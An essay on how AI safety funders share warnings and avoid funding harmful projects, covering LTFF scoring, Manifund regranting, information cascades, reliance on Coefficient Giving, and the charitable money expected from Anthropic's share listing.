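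Under this arrangement, if a warning persuades the larger funder to withdraw, the smaller one must pay $150,000 instead of $67,000 and may reconsider. But no funder or evaluator can block another funder's grant. If Habryka's team refuses to process a payment through its own nonprofit or company, the funder can send the money directly.

Some warnings may not reach everyone, because evaluators choose who can read their written evaluations. Evaluators also earn 2% of the money they direct, so they have a more direct financial reason to find good grants than to explain why a bad one should not be made. Funders can give individuals a budget for immediate grants with as little review as they like, so a grant may go out before anyone else has read the proposal.

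### Scores at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund averaged its managers' scores, so strong objections counted for more than mild ones. One manager investigated each application and scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold, which was 2.9 when it published *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like* in 2023.

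If one manager scored a project −5 and all the others scored it +4, the grant would pass only if there were at least eight others. If the sceptic thought the project useless instead of harmful and scored it 0, three others would be enough. In a team of six, one manager who feared serious harm could therefore block a grant that the other five scored +4, unless they raised their scores.

The fund's scoring method guided only its own decisions. An applicant could take a rejected proposal to another funder, who would not see the scores. *Our grantmaking process* describes almost the same method at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which is particularly wary of work that makes dangerous AI look safe. Caleb Parikh led both funds, so another funder should hesitate to treat rejections from both as two independent opinions.

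### Regranting at Manifund

Manifund's regrantors are AI safety experts, who usually have a budget of $100,000 or more each. A regrantor finds a project, decides how much to give it and publishes an explanation. Manifund reviews the recommendation and sends the money, sometimes in less than a week. Manifund (2025) argues that letting regrantors decide alone encourages speculative grants and avoids the problems of committees.

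Anyone can object to a grant because the explanations are public, but the money may be paid out before a critic notices the project. Only the regrantor or Manifund can stop the grant. The programme can also allow grants that another institution's caution would have prevented. Manifund cited as an advantage that one regrantor, who worked at Longview Philanthropy, could make grants Longview might be unwilling to endorse publicly.

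Manifund (2026) wants to expand from 13 regrantors to about 35. It argues that a few big successes are enough to show that the programme is worthwhile. That reasoning holds if the failures only waste money. A count of grants that did harm would be useful alongside its list of successes.

### Shared records and private questions

Funders increasingly see the same applications. Lightcone Commons imports them from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai, so an applicant may reach several funders with one proposal. Sharing applications helps a sceptic learn that a project is seeking money, but to warn other funders, the sceptic still has to write the objection where they will read it.

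Manifund's *Trace* is a database of AI safety grants drawn from public sources. A funder can use it to see who has supported an organisation before, but not who considered the organisation and refused, because funders rarely publish refusals. The Long-Term Future Fund came closest to doing so in *The Grant Decision Boundary*, which described projects the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected but fictionalised the details to protect applicants. Donors could use these examples to understand what the fund would and wouldn't support, but not to learn of its concerns about a particular project.

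Funders share most warnings about particular projects privately. A grantmaker who suspects that others have rejected a proposal can ask them, and they can answer frankly without publishing anything. But a new donor with a taste for risk may not know whom to ask, or may not want to know.

One participant in a debate about a shared funding database proposed a "query database" instead, in which a trusted third party would know about every rejection. A funder considering a project would ask whether anyone had turned it down, and if someone had, the third party would introduce the two funders. The participant feared that an open database would attract entrepreneurs who ignored the dangers, and expected cautious funders to be the ones using a query service. But the service would then mostly help people who were already careful.

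### What the next funder can learn from a rejection

An applicant who asks one funder after another will eventually reach the most optimistic one, who may not know how many others have already refused. If the others refused because they expected harm, that would be important for this funder to know, but most rejections are much weaker evidence of harm.

Funders can learn far more from the reason for a rejection than from the rejection itself. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund accepted about 37% of applications between January 2022 and April 2023. If a fund with this acceptance rate received 100 applications, five of them for harmful projects, and rejected four of those five, about 6% of its 63 rejections would be of harmful projects, compared with 5% of all the applications. If three such funds independently rejected the same project, the chance that it was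 harmful would still be only about 10%. But if the fund labelled six of its rejections "probably harmful" and was right about three, the next funder should think a labelled project has a 50% chance of being harmful.

Luke Muehlhauser similarly wrote that Open Philanthropy's AI staff often disagreed about which grants were good enough and did not decide by majority vote. He said that a decision not to recommend a grant had therefore never implied, as some people assumed, that most of the organization's staff thought it less cost-effective than the grants it did recommend. A critic replied that staff had said until late 2023 that it would be very unusual to reject a grant most of them considered better than average.

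The donor's preferences can matter too. Good Ventures, for example, prefers not to fund conservative advocacy. Manifund tells its regrantors that Open Philanthropy sometimes likes a project but cannot support it because of the risk to its reputation, and that at other times Open Philanthropy lacks information or is wrong.

By contrast, the query-database proposal suggests that big funders of work on AI risk mostly reject projects because they doubt that the effect would be good, and seldom to save money. If so, a refusal from one of them deserves more weight than in the example above. Funders could settle the question by recording one reason for each rejection, such as "probably harmful", "too little benefit", "outside our remit" or "not enough time to assess".

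### Confidentiality, fairness and delay

Applicants often have good reasons for privacy. A proposal may contain personal details, an unpublished idea or a description of how to do something dangerous. Sharing such a description widely to warn funders could cause the harm they were being warned about. Bergal and colleagues cover 327 grants, and 52 of the recipients asked the fund not to publish a report. The fund explained in *May 2021* (2021) that it could also make anonymous grants and refer applicants to private donors who would not publish anything.

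The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants that it may pass their applications to other funders who might want to support them, but that it otherwise won't share its evaluations without permission. A funder could keep such a promise and still ask applicants to agree in advance to let it share serious concerns with other funders. Few honest applicants would lose much by agreeing, although some might worry about who decides which concerns are serious.

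A shared warning can also ruin an applicant who did nothing wrong. The 2021 recommender observed that one vague sentence about an organisation's competence could badly hurt its chances, which gave organisations a strong incentive to avoid loud complaints. The discussions filtered out some bad actors but were not "a robust justice system". An applicant who never learns of an accusation cannot correct it, and if every funder hears the same rumour, a single mistake can cut off all funding. A fair warning would include the specific harm, the evidence and the writer's level of confidence. It would also be dated, so that an old concern does not follow someone for years.

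Consultation also takes time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund takes six to eight months to complete a round, compared with a median response time of 29 days at the Long-Term Future Fund and less than a week for Manifund's fastest grants. Consultation doesn't explain all of the difference, because the fund's S-process runs once a year and would be slow even without discussion. Lightcone Commons planned rounds every three months, and Habryka hoped to make them monthly in 2027. A funder could also wait longer on riskier grants, for example by paying quickly for a researcher's travel but waiting for objections before paying for a publicity campaign.

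### Why written judgments should come before discussion

When funders can see what others decided, they may copy one another. An information cascade begins when people have good reason to follow earlier decisions even if their own evidence points the other way, and from then on others learn nothing new from their choices.

Suppose the 15 funders from the earlier example, whose private evidence about a project is right 75% of the time, now decide in order, and each can see that the earlier ones refused. Good and bad projects are still equally common. If the first two refuse, the third should refuse even if its own evidence is favourable, because two unfavourable pieces of evidence outweigh one favourable one. Every later funder is in the same position, so the last 13 assessments have no effect.

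| What the 15 funders do | Chance that a bad project goes ahead | Chance that a good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Decide without knowing of earlier refusals | 99% | over 99.9% |
| See earlier refusals and decide in turn | 44% | 94% |
| Write down independent judgments, then follow the majority | 2% | 98% |

Knowing about earlier refusals more than halves the chance that a bad project goes ahead, but the outcome then depends almost entirely on the first two funders. If they refused only because they had run out of money, and the others misread this as a warning, a good project would fail. Collecting funders' independent judgments before any of them decides makes good projects more likely to go ahead and bad ones less likely, because the decision then uses all the evidence.

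Approvals also spread from one funder to another. Manifund believes that early public comments by two of its regrantors probably helped Timaeus, an AI safety research group, raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Timaeus later joined another organisation, and the merged group received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. The early supporters may well have been right, and later funders had more evidence. But public praise could also help a harmful project raise money. The 2021 recommender saw past results copied from one decision to the next, and some applicants received six- or seven-figure grants after very little investigation.

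In the S-process, recommenders evaluate applications before they discuss them, which partly guards against copying. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund has its managers read the lead investigator's assessment before they add their scores, which saves time but lets one person's first impression influence everyone. On Lightcone Commons, funding orders are visible to all funders and evaluators by default, so a busy evaluator can look at a respected colleague's ranking before making their own. Each could hide other people's scores until an evaluator had submitted a score and a few sentences of explanation. Evaluators would then discuss the application, and the software would keep both the original and the revised scores.

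Having evaluators first judge grants separately prevents them from copying each other, but evaluators who think alike will still make the same mistakes. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, worries that new donors will give their money to cautious regranting organisations that make correlated mistakes, and hopes that a platform with varied evaluators will do better. But many of the same people are involved with several funders. Mowshowitz has taken part in four rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. Habryka has worked on both and on the Long-Term Future Fund. Such people bring useful knowledge from one funder to the next, but they also repeat their mistakes.

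### Telling applicants that a project looks harmful

Funders usually send a short refusal, so applicants can assume that the problem was money. In a forum discussion of centralised grantmaking, one participant proposed that the funder instead tell the applicant plainly that the project might do more harm than good, and offer a conversation with a specialist employed to handle such cases. The specialist would try to talk the applicant out of the project or, failing that, help to make it safer. A draft letter also suggested careers advice, to give the applicant something else to try.

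The argument for explicit warnings is that refusing an applicant without explanation often doesn't stop the project. An applicant who has already done some work and made a few contacts can probably find a rich individual to pay, especially in a fashionable field such as AI. Another participant agreed, saying that well-meaning people find ambiguous signals hard to interpret. People in the effective altruism movement had already begun approaching such applicants, but were less open about their reasons. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already asks recommenders to give some positive or negative feedback to the organisations they evaluate, so it could add explicit warnings with little extra work.

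The supporter mainly worried that few people are qualified to have these conversations. The proposal's author accepted that the letter might seem dramatic and suggested sending it only to applicants who were likely to go ahead anyway. An applicant who learns which part of a proposal alarmed one funder can also leave it out when approaching the next. Funders could limit this by recording the concern where other funders can find it. A mistaken warning might discourage a newcomer from a project that would have done good, a risk funders could reduce by inviting the applicant to reply before they record anything.

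### Whether consultation has stopped harmful grants

The best evidence that warnings work comes from the 2021 S-process round, which distributed $9.6 million. At first, some recommenders wanted to fund several organisations that others considered harmful. After discussion, many of those organisations received nothing, although nobody had the power to block them. The organisations' names and later work are not public. The discussion may have prevented harm, or it may have given nervous people too much influence over good projects. The recommender who described the round thought it involved some risk aversion, and also complained that they had failed to convince colleagues of other dangers.

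Discussion caught at least one error in that round. An organisation received less money because recommenders found that its claims of impact relied on an invalid calculation that it had left uncorrected after someone pointed out the problem. Consultation can also raise a grant. *SFF is very suboptimal* describes how its author persuaded a colleague to value larger grants to some applicants, though a commenter who may have been that colleague said the original figures made more sense in context.

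In the clearest case where funders may have wrongly stopped good work, Habryka told Austin Chen of Manifund in a 2026 conversation that the fund's managers had blocked all speculation grants to advocacy organisations, after about 25 of them had been told to expect money. Habryka guessed that this delayed $3 million to $10 million in funding, and gave it as the main reason for starting a rival platform. The groups could still receive money later from the main round. Nobody has shown that their work would have done harm, or how much good the delay prevented. But the episode shows that a few managers can stop grants that recommenders and grantors cannot stop.

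The fund may already have better evidence, since its operators say their software records every edit that recommenders make. Comparing the curves before and after each discussion would show how often a warning changed where money went, and whether the warnings came from many people or only a few. To find out whether the warnings were right, someone would also have to follow the rejected projects, including those that found another funder.

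## One dominant funder or many independent ones

When one organisation supplies nearly all the money in a field, the unilateralist's curse hardly arises, and there are few other funders to warn about a bad grant. But nobody else has the money to correct that organisation's mistakes.

### Two kinds of error

Any group of funders will sometimes pay for a harmful project and sometimes miss a good one. The table applies the model of the curse to a harmful project worth −1 and a good one worth +1. In the last two columns, half of the variance in the funders' errors comes from something they share, such as an adviser.

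| Who must approve | Harmful project funded (independent errors) | Good project missed (independent errors) | Harmful project funded (half shared) | Good project missed (half shared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only funder | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Any one of five | 58% | 0.01% | 41% | 1.5% |
| Any two of five | 18% | 0.3% | 21% | 5% |
| A majority of five | 3% | 3% | 11% | 11% |

Five funders who can each act alone almost never miss the good project, but they fund the harmful one more often than not. If harm and benefit are equally large, five such funders do better than one only when fewer than about 27% of proposals are harmful. If the harm is ten times as large as the benefit but no easier to recognise, they do better only when fewer than 4% of proposals are harmful.

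A majority vote does well at both rejecting harmful grants and approving good ones, but it requires funders to accept being outvoted, and the main AI safety funders each keep the right to decide alone.

If 80% of the variance in the five funders' errors is shared, the chance that at least one funds the harmful project falls to 30%, but the chance that all five miss the good one rises to 5%. A majority of the five then makes each error 14% of the time. If the funders' errors are identical, every figure in the table becomes 16%.

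### How a dominant funder can end a good project

If nobody else can afford a project, a dominant funder's refusal blocks it, as in the spoiler case, even though the funder has no formal veto. Smaller donors may also read the refusal as a warning and withdraw.

Applicants also adapt, and some may never apply to a dominant funder because they expect it to refuse. If a quarter of the people with good projects do this, the funder supports only 63% of good projects (0.75 × 0.84). Even a perfect audit of its applications would put the share it missed at 16% instead of 37%, because the audit would leave out projects that were never submitted.

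A cut that is small for a funder can remove most of a small field's income. In 2024, Good Ventures decided to leave a handful of areas that together made up less than 5% of its annual grants, and to stop expanding into new causes for the time being. People who followed its animal grants listed wild animals and invertebrates, including farmed shrimp, among the areas affected. Good Ventures also had no plans to fund research on whether AI systems might deserve moral concern, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore. Open Philanthropy apologised to the grantees for the surprise and called heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk.

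Moskovitz said he withdrew because every cause took some of his limited energy, and nobody had yet convinced him that insects were a better use of it than chickens, cows or pigs. He preferred to let someone who felt strongly about insects take over. These reasons had little to do with harm, so another donor who treated the withdrawal as evidence of danger would have misread it.

Good Ventures' reluctance to fund some conservative AI policy work may also have affected who applied. Open Philanthropy's staff thought this work lacked good proposals, not money. A critic replied that the staff did not know most of the people who could do it, partly because of earlier choices by the two organisations. Both could be right, because if conservatives expect a refusal and work on something else, the shortage of proposals will be real and the funder will have helped create it.

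By October 2025 Good Ventures had become willing to consider funding, case by case, research on AI systems' moral status and a wider range of right-of-centre policy work. That helps new applicants, but it is hard to build an organisation in an area that its main possible funder has closed and partly reopened within two years.

A dominant funder can also discourage rivals. A developer of grantmaking tools for other donors complained that Open Philanthropy had refused to fund the work and discouraged it. Another person replied that Tallinn was the natural person to pay for the tools, since he would use them, and that a programme dependent on Open Philanthropy's money would not be truly independent. Moskovitz agreed that having Good Ventures as the sole funder made it harder to find others. He had hoped that FTX was the start of a more varied group of donors, and he became preoccupied with the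 problem after FTX collapsed.

### The dominant funder's own case for more funders

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that other donors could correct the organisation's blind spots. For example, Coefficient Giving was slow to respond when advances in AI made technical safety research more valuable. It was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been supporting some of that research in the meantime.

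It also argues that policy groups benefit from donors who share their politics or come from their region. A second large foundation with the same politics, location and advisers would therefore solve only part of the problem.

Many of Good Ventures' best grantees want to get less than half of their money from any one source. If a group will accept just under half from Good Ventures, each extra dollar from someone else allows Good Ventures to add almost another dollar. If the limit is a third, each outside dollar allows only 50 cents. If a small donor leaves, the group may also have to accept less from its largest supporter.

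For these reasons, Coefficient Giving says it can usually recommend grants to outside donors that are two to five times as cost-effective as the least valuable AI safety grants Good Ventures makes. This is its own estimate and depends on judging work whose effects may take years to appear. The estimate is plausible for grants that Good Ventures declined because of its politics or limited attention.

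But donors who rely on this advice add money and a different reputation, and only a little independent judgment. Although they turn down most of the recommendations, they choose mainly from projects that the same staff have already found and approved.

### How concentrated the money is

According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and helping them start careers in the field). It was on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026.

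No other funder that specialises in AI safety has published figures close to these. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators recommended about $34 million in 2025, a tenth as much. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, about ten times what the Long-Term Future Fund gave away over its entire existence. Coefficient Giving's commitments grew about sixfold in two years and could fall as fast, so a change of mind there can greatly alter the whole field's income.

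Its share of all funding is harder to establish. In 2025 it estimated that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change (roughly $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023) as on AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security, of which the $168 million would be 22% to 37%. The organisation's share would be higher if the $168 million excludes its policy grants.

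An October 2026 estimate gave Coefficient Giving a much larger share, about 71% of $2.9 billion in mapped funding. This estimate needs checking against the original list of grants before anyone relies on it. A map can include only the money its maker could trace, so private gifts may be missing. If the total covers several years, it is also a poor guide to who could fund a project today.

Judgment may be more concentrated than money, because one staff can advise many donors. In 2025, Coefficient Giving more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its annual letter. Its funding is now more diverse, but the same people still recommend the grants.

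### The new donors

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the company had sold 980 million of them at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The listing could create several large sources of charitable money.

| Source | Estimated value | Share price used | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|---|
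| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | $87.64 | No timetable yet |
| Shares pledged by employees | $23 billion | About $95 | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | $53 billion | About $95 | Depends on employees' gifts |
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | $112 billion | $83 | Mostly within a year of the listing |

The largest figure, the founders' pledges, is the least certain. Anthropic's filing for the share sale calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients. The other three sources are uncertain because their value depends on the share price, which fell from about $95 to $87.64 between the first day of trading and the following Monday. That cut their combined value from $156 billion to $144 billion.

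Many employees will use donor-advised funds, accounts in which a donor gives up the money immediately but can recommend grants from it later. These funds have no minimum annual payout, so the money may take years to reach a charity. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says that few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes. He expects the sense of danger and promise around AI to make these donors act faster.

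Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. According to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026), Anthropic has suggested that its fund might address AI's effects on jobs, and says it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The fund may therefore do little for the policy advocates who most need varied donors. Employees may prefer to give to global health or animal welfare. But even 1% of their pledges and matching gifts combined would be about $760 million, more than twice what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025.

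Some of the new money will come from many separate donors and some from single organisations. About half of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees take part in its donation programme, so there could be more than 2,600 individual donors. The Public Benefit Fund, by contrast, is a single company that Anthropic wholly owns. The OpenAI Foundation, which holds a 26% stake in OpenAI, is also a single decision-maker. If either began giving heavily to AI safety, it could become a second dominant funder, and it would obviously find it difficult to fund criticism of the AI company it is tied to.

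Berger said in July that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot but that he did not expect it to play an overwhelmingly dominant role. He could be right about its share of the money but wrong about its influence if many of the new donors come to it for advice.

### Why many donors may still make the same mistake

Most of Anthropic's employees chose to help build powerful AI, presumably because they thought that work could do more good than harm. If that belief is wrong, many of them will misjudge the same grants, such as those for programmes that train safety researchers who then join AI companies. They also have colleagues in common and may consult the same few advisers.

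But they don't all think alike, as Jacob Coxon's resignation showed. Donors who have seen the technology from the inside may also notice dangers that outsiders miss.

Shared errors are especially troublesome when there are thousands of donors, because they remove most of the accuracy gained by averaging many estimates but only slightly reduce the risk that someone funds a harmful project. Suppose 2,650 people judge the same project and half of the variance in their errors is shared. Averaging all their estimates would be only about as accurate as averaging two independent ones, because averaging cannot remove a mistake that everyone makes. But their individual errors would still differ, so if each of them saw the proposal and could pay for it alone, there would be about a 98% chance that at least one of them would fund a project worth −1.

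In practice no donor will see every proposal, and many projects cost more than one employee can give. Both limits reduce the danger. Shared platforms remove the first limit by showing more proposals to more donors, so they need to show the objections too.

Many of the donors could also lose their money together. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter said that Claude had put the chance at 10% and that their own guess was, if anything, higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth in AI, along with the OpenAI Foundation and the companies' employees.

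If five funders each had an independent 10% chance of losing most of their money, the chance that all five would do so would be one in 100,000, but if they all owned the same shares, it would be 10%. An 80% fall would reduce the $144 billion from Anthropic's fund, employees and matching gifts to about $29 billion. Commenters told Chen that this might matter less than it seems, because a crash would probably mean that AI was advancing more slowly. But a crash could also come from competition or a government order while the technology kept improving, and safety groups would then lose income they still needed.

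Dina (2026) recalls the obvious precedent, FTX, in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*. Many charities could again come to depend on one asset, although Bankman-Fried's fortune rested on a fraud and nobody has shown anything of the kind at Anthropic.

Shares that keep their value can still be hard to sell. In *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, a discussion of Anthropic's early backers, a donor who invests in start-ups and gives away the proceeds calls being unable to sell "a big constraint". He accepts that his approach works badly if transformative AI arrives very soon.

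Established funders are already planning around the expected money. According to Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures have promised $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations from 2026 to 2028, partly because they expect to have more money later and other donors to give more. This is sensible if the forecast is right, but if it is wrong, the established funders will have spent more just before the new funding fails to arrive.

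The exposure to AI shares also affects people who investigate AI companies. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, to help investigate the Hugging Face breach. Redwood depends on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the market value of the companies being investigated. An investigator whose findings hurt AI shares could reduce its future funding. This doesn't prove any investigator has softened a finding, but funders who own no AI shares would reduce the worry.

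### Arrangements between the extremes

A few independent funders are enough for a field to escape the worst effects of having only one. In the model, a second independent funder cuts the chance of missing a project worth +1 from 16% to 2.5%, and a third cuts it to 0.4%. After that, extra funders mainly add to the risk of funding a harmful project. Murphy suggests that no source should supply more than about 10% of a field's money, which would require at least ten funders. That many would protect the field well against one donor's bankruptcy, but the field would also need some check on harmful grants.

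Three or four large funders would be a better target if they had different advisers, politics and sources of wealth. A foundation built on retail or property money might add more independence than three built on AI shares. It would also need its own grantmakers, and finding them takes time in such a small field.

Requiring a second approval makes a larger group of funders safer with little extra effort. In the model, when a project needs approval from at least two of five funders, a harmful project is only slightly more likely to go ahead than with a lone funder, and far fewer good projects go unfunded. This works only if the two funders judge the project separately.

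Funders could reserve this check for large grants. If a group made 90 grants of $100,000 and ten of $5 million, requiring a second opinion on grants above $1 million would cover a tenth of the grants but about 85% of the money. However, the harm a grant can do does not depend on its size. The horsepox work reportedly cost about $100,000, so it would not have needed a second opinion under this rule.

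Risk therefore has to be a separate trigger for review. Funders could list the kinds of project that always need a second opinion, such as publishing dangerous technical details, launching a national political campaign or helping an AI developer expand. A list is cruder than judgment, but it stops an enthusiastic grantmaker from deciding that a favourite project is too safe to need review. Funders could ask the reviewer only whether the project might do serious harm, so that the first funder can still back an idea the reviewer thinks will fail.

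If the second opinion always has to come from the dominant funder, the rule turns that funder's influence into a veto. Any of several funders, or a paid reviewer with no stake in the project, should be able to provide it. A deadline would also help, because otherwise a busy reviewer could block a project by never replying.

Letting each funder act alone is better for small grants whose effects a funder can reverse. Suppose five funders can each support a trial, and whoever pays can always stop a harmful one after it has done a tenth of its damage. The group still starts the project worth −1 in 58% of cases, but each mistake does 0.1 units of harm instead of one. If good and harmful projects are equally common, the average value per proposal is 0.47 units, the same as with a majority vote but without the delay. This result depends on being able to stop the project, so it applies to a pilot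 course but not to a publication.

These rules would be most useful to the new donors, who have few colleagues to ask and no past grants to learn from. Most Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, so established funders have a few months to offer them reviewers and a list of risky grants.
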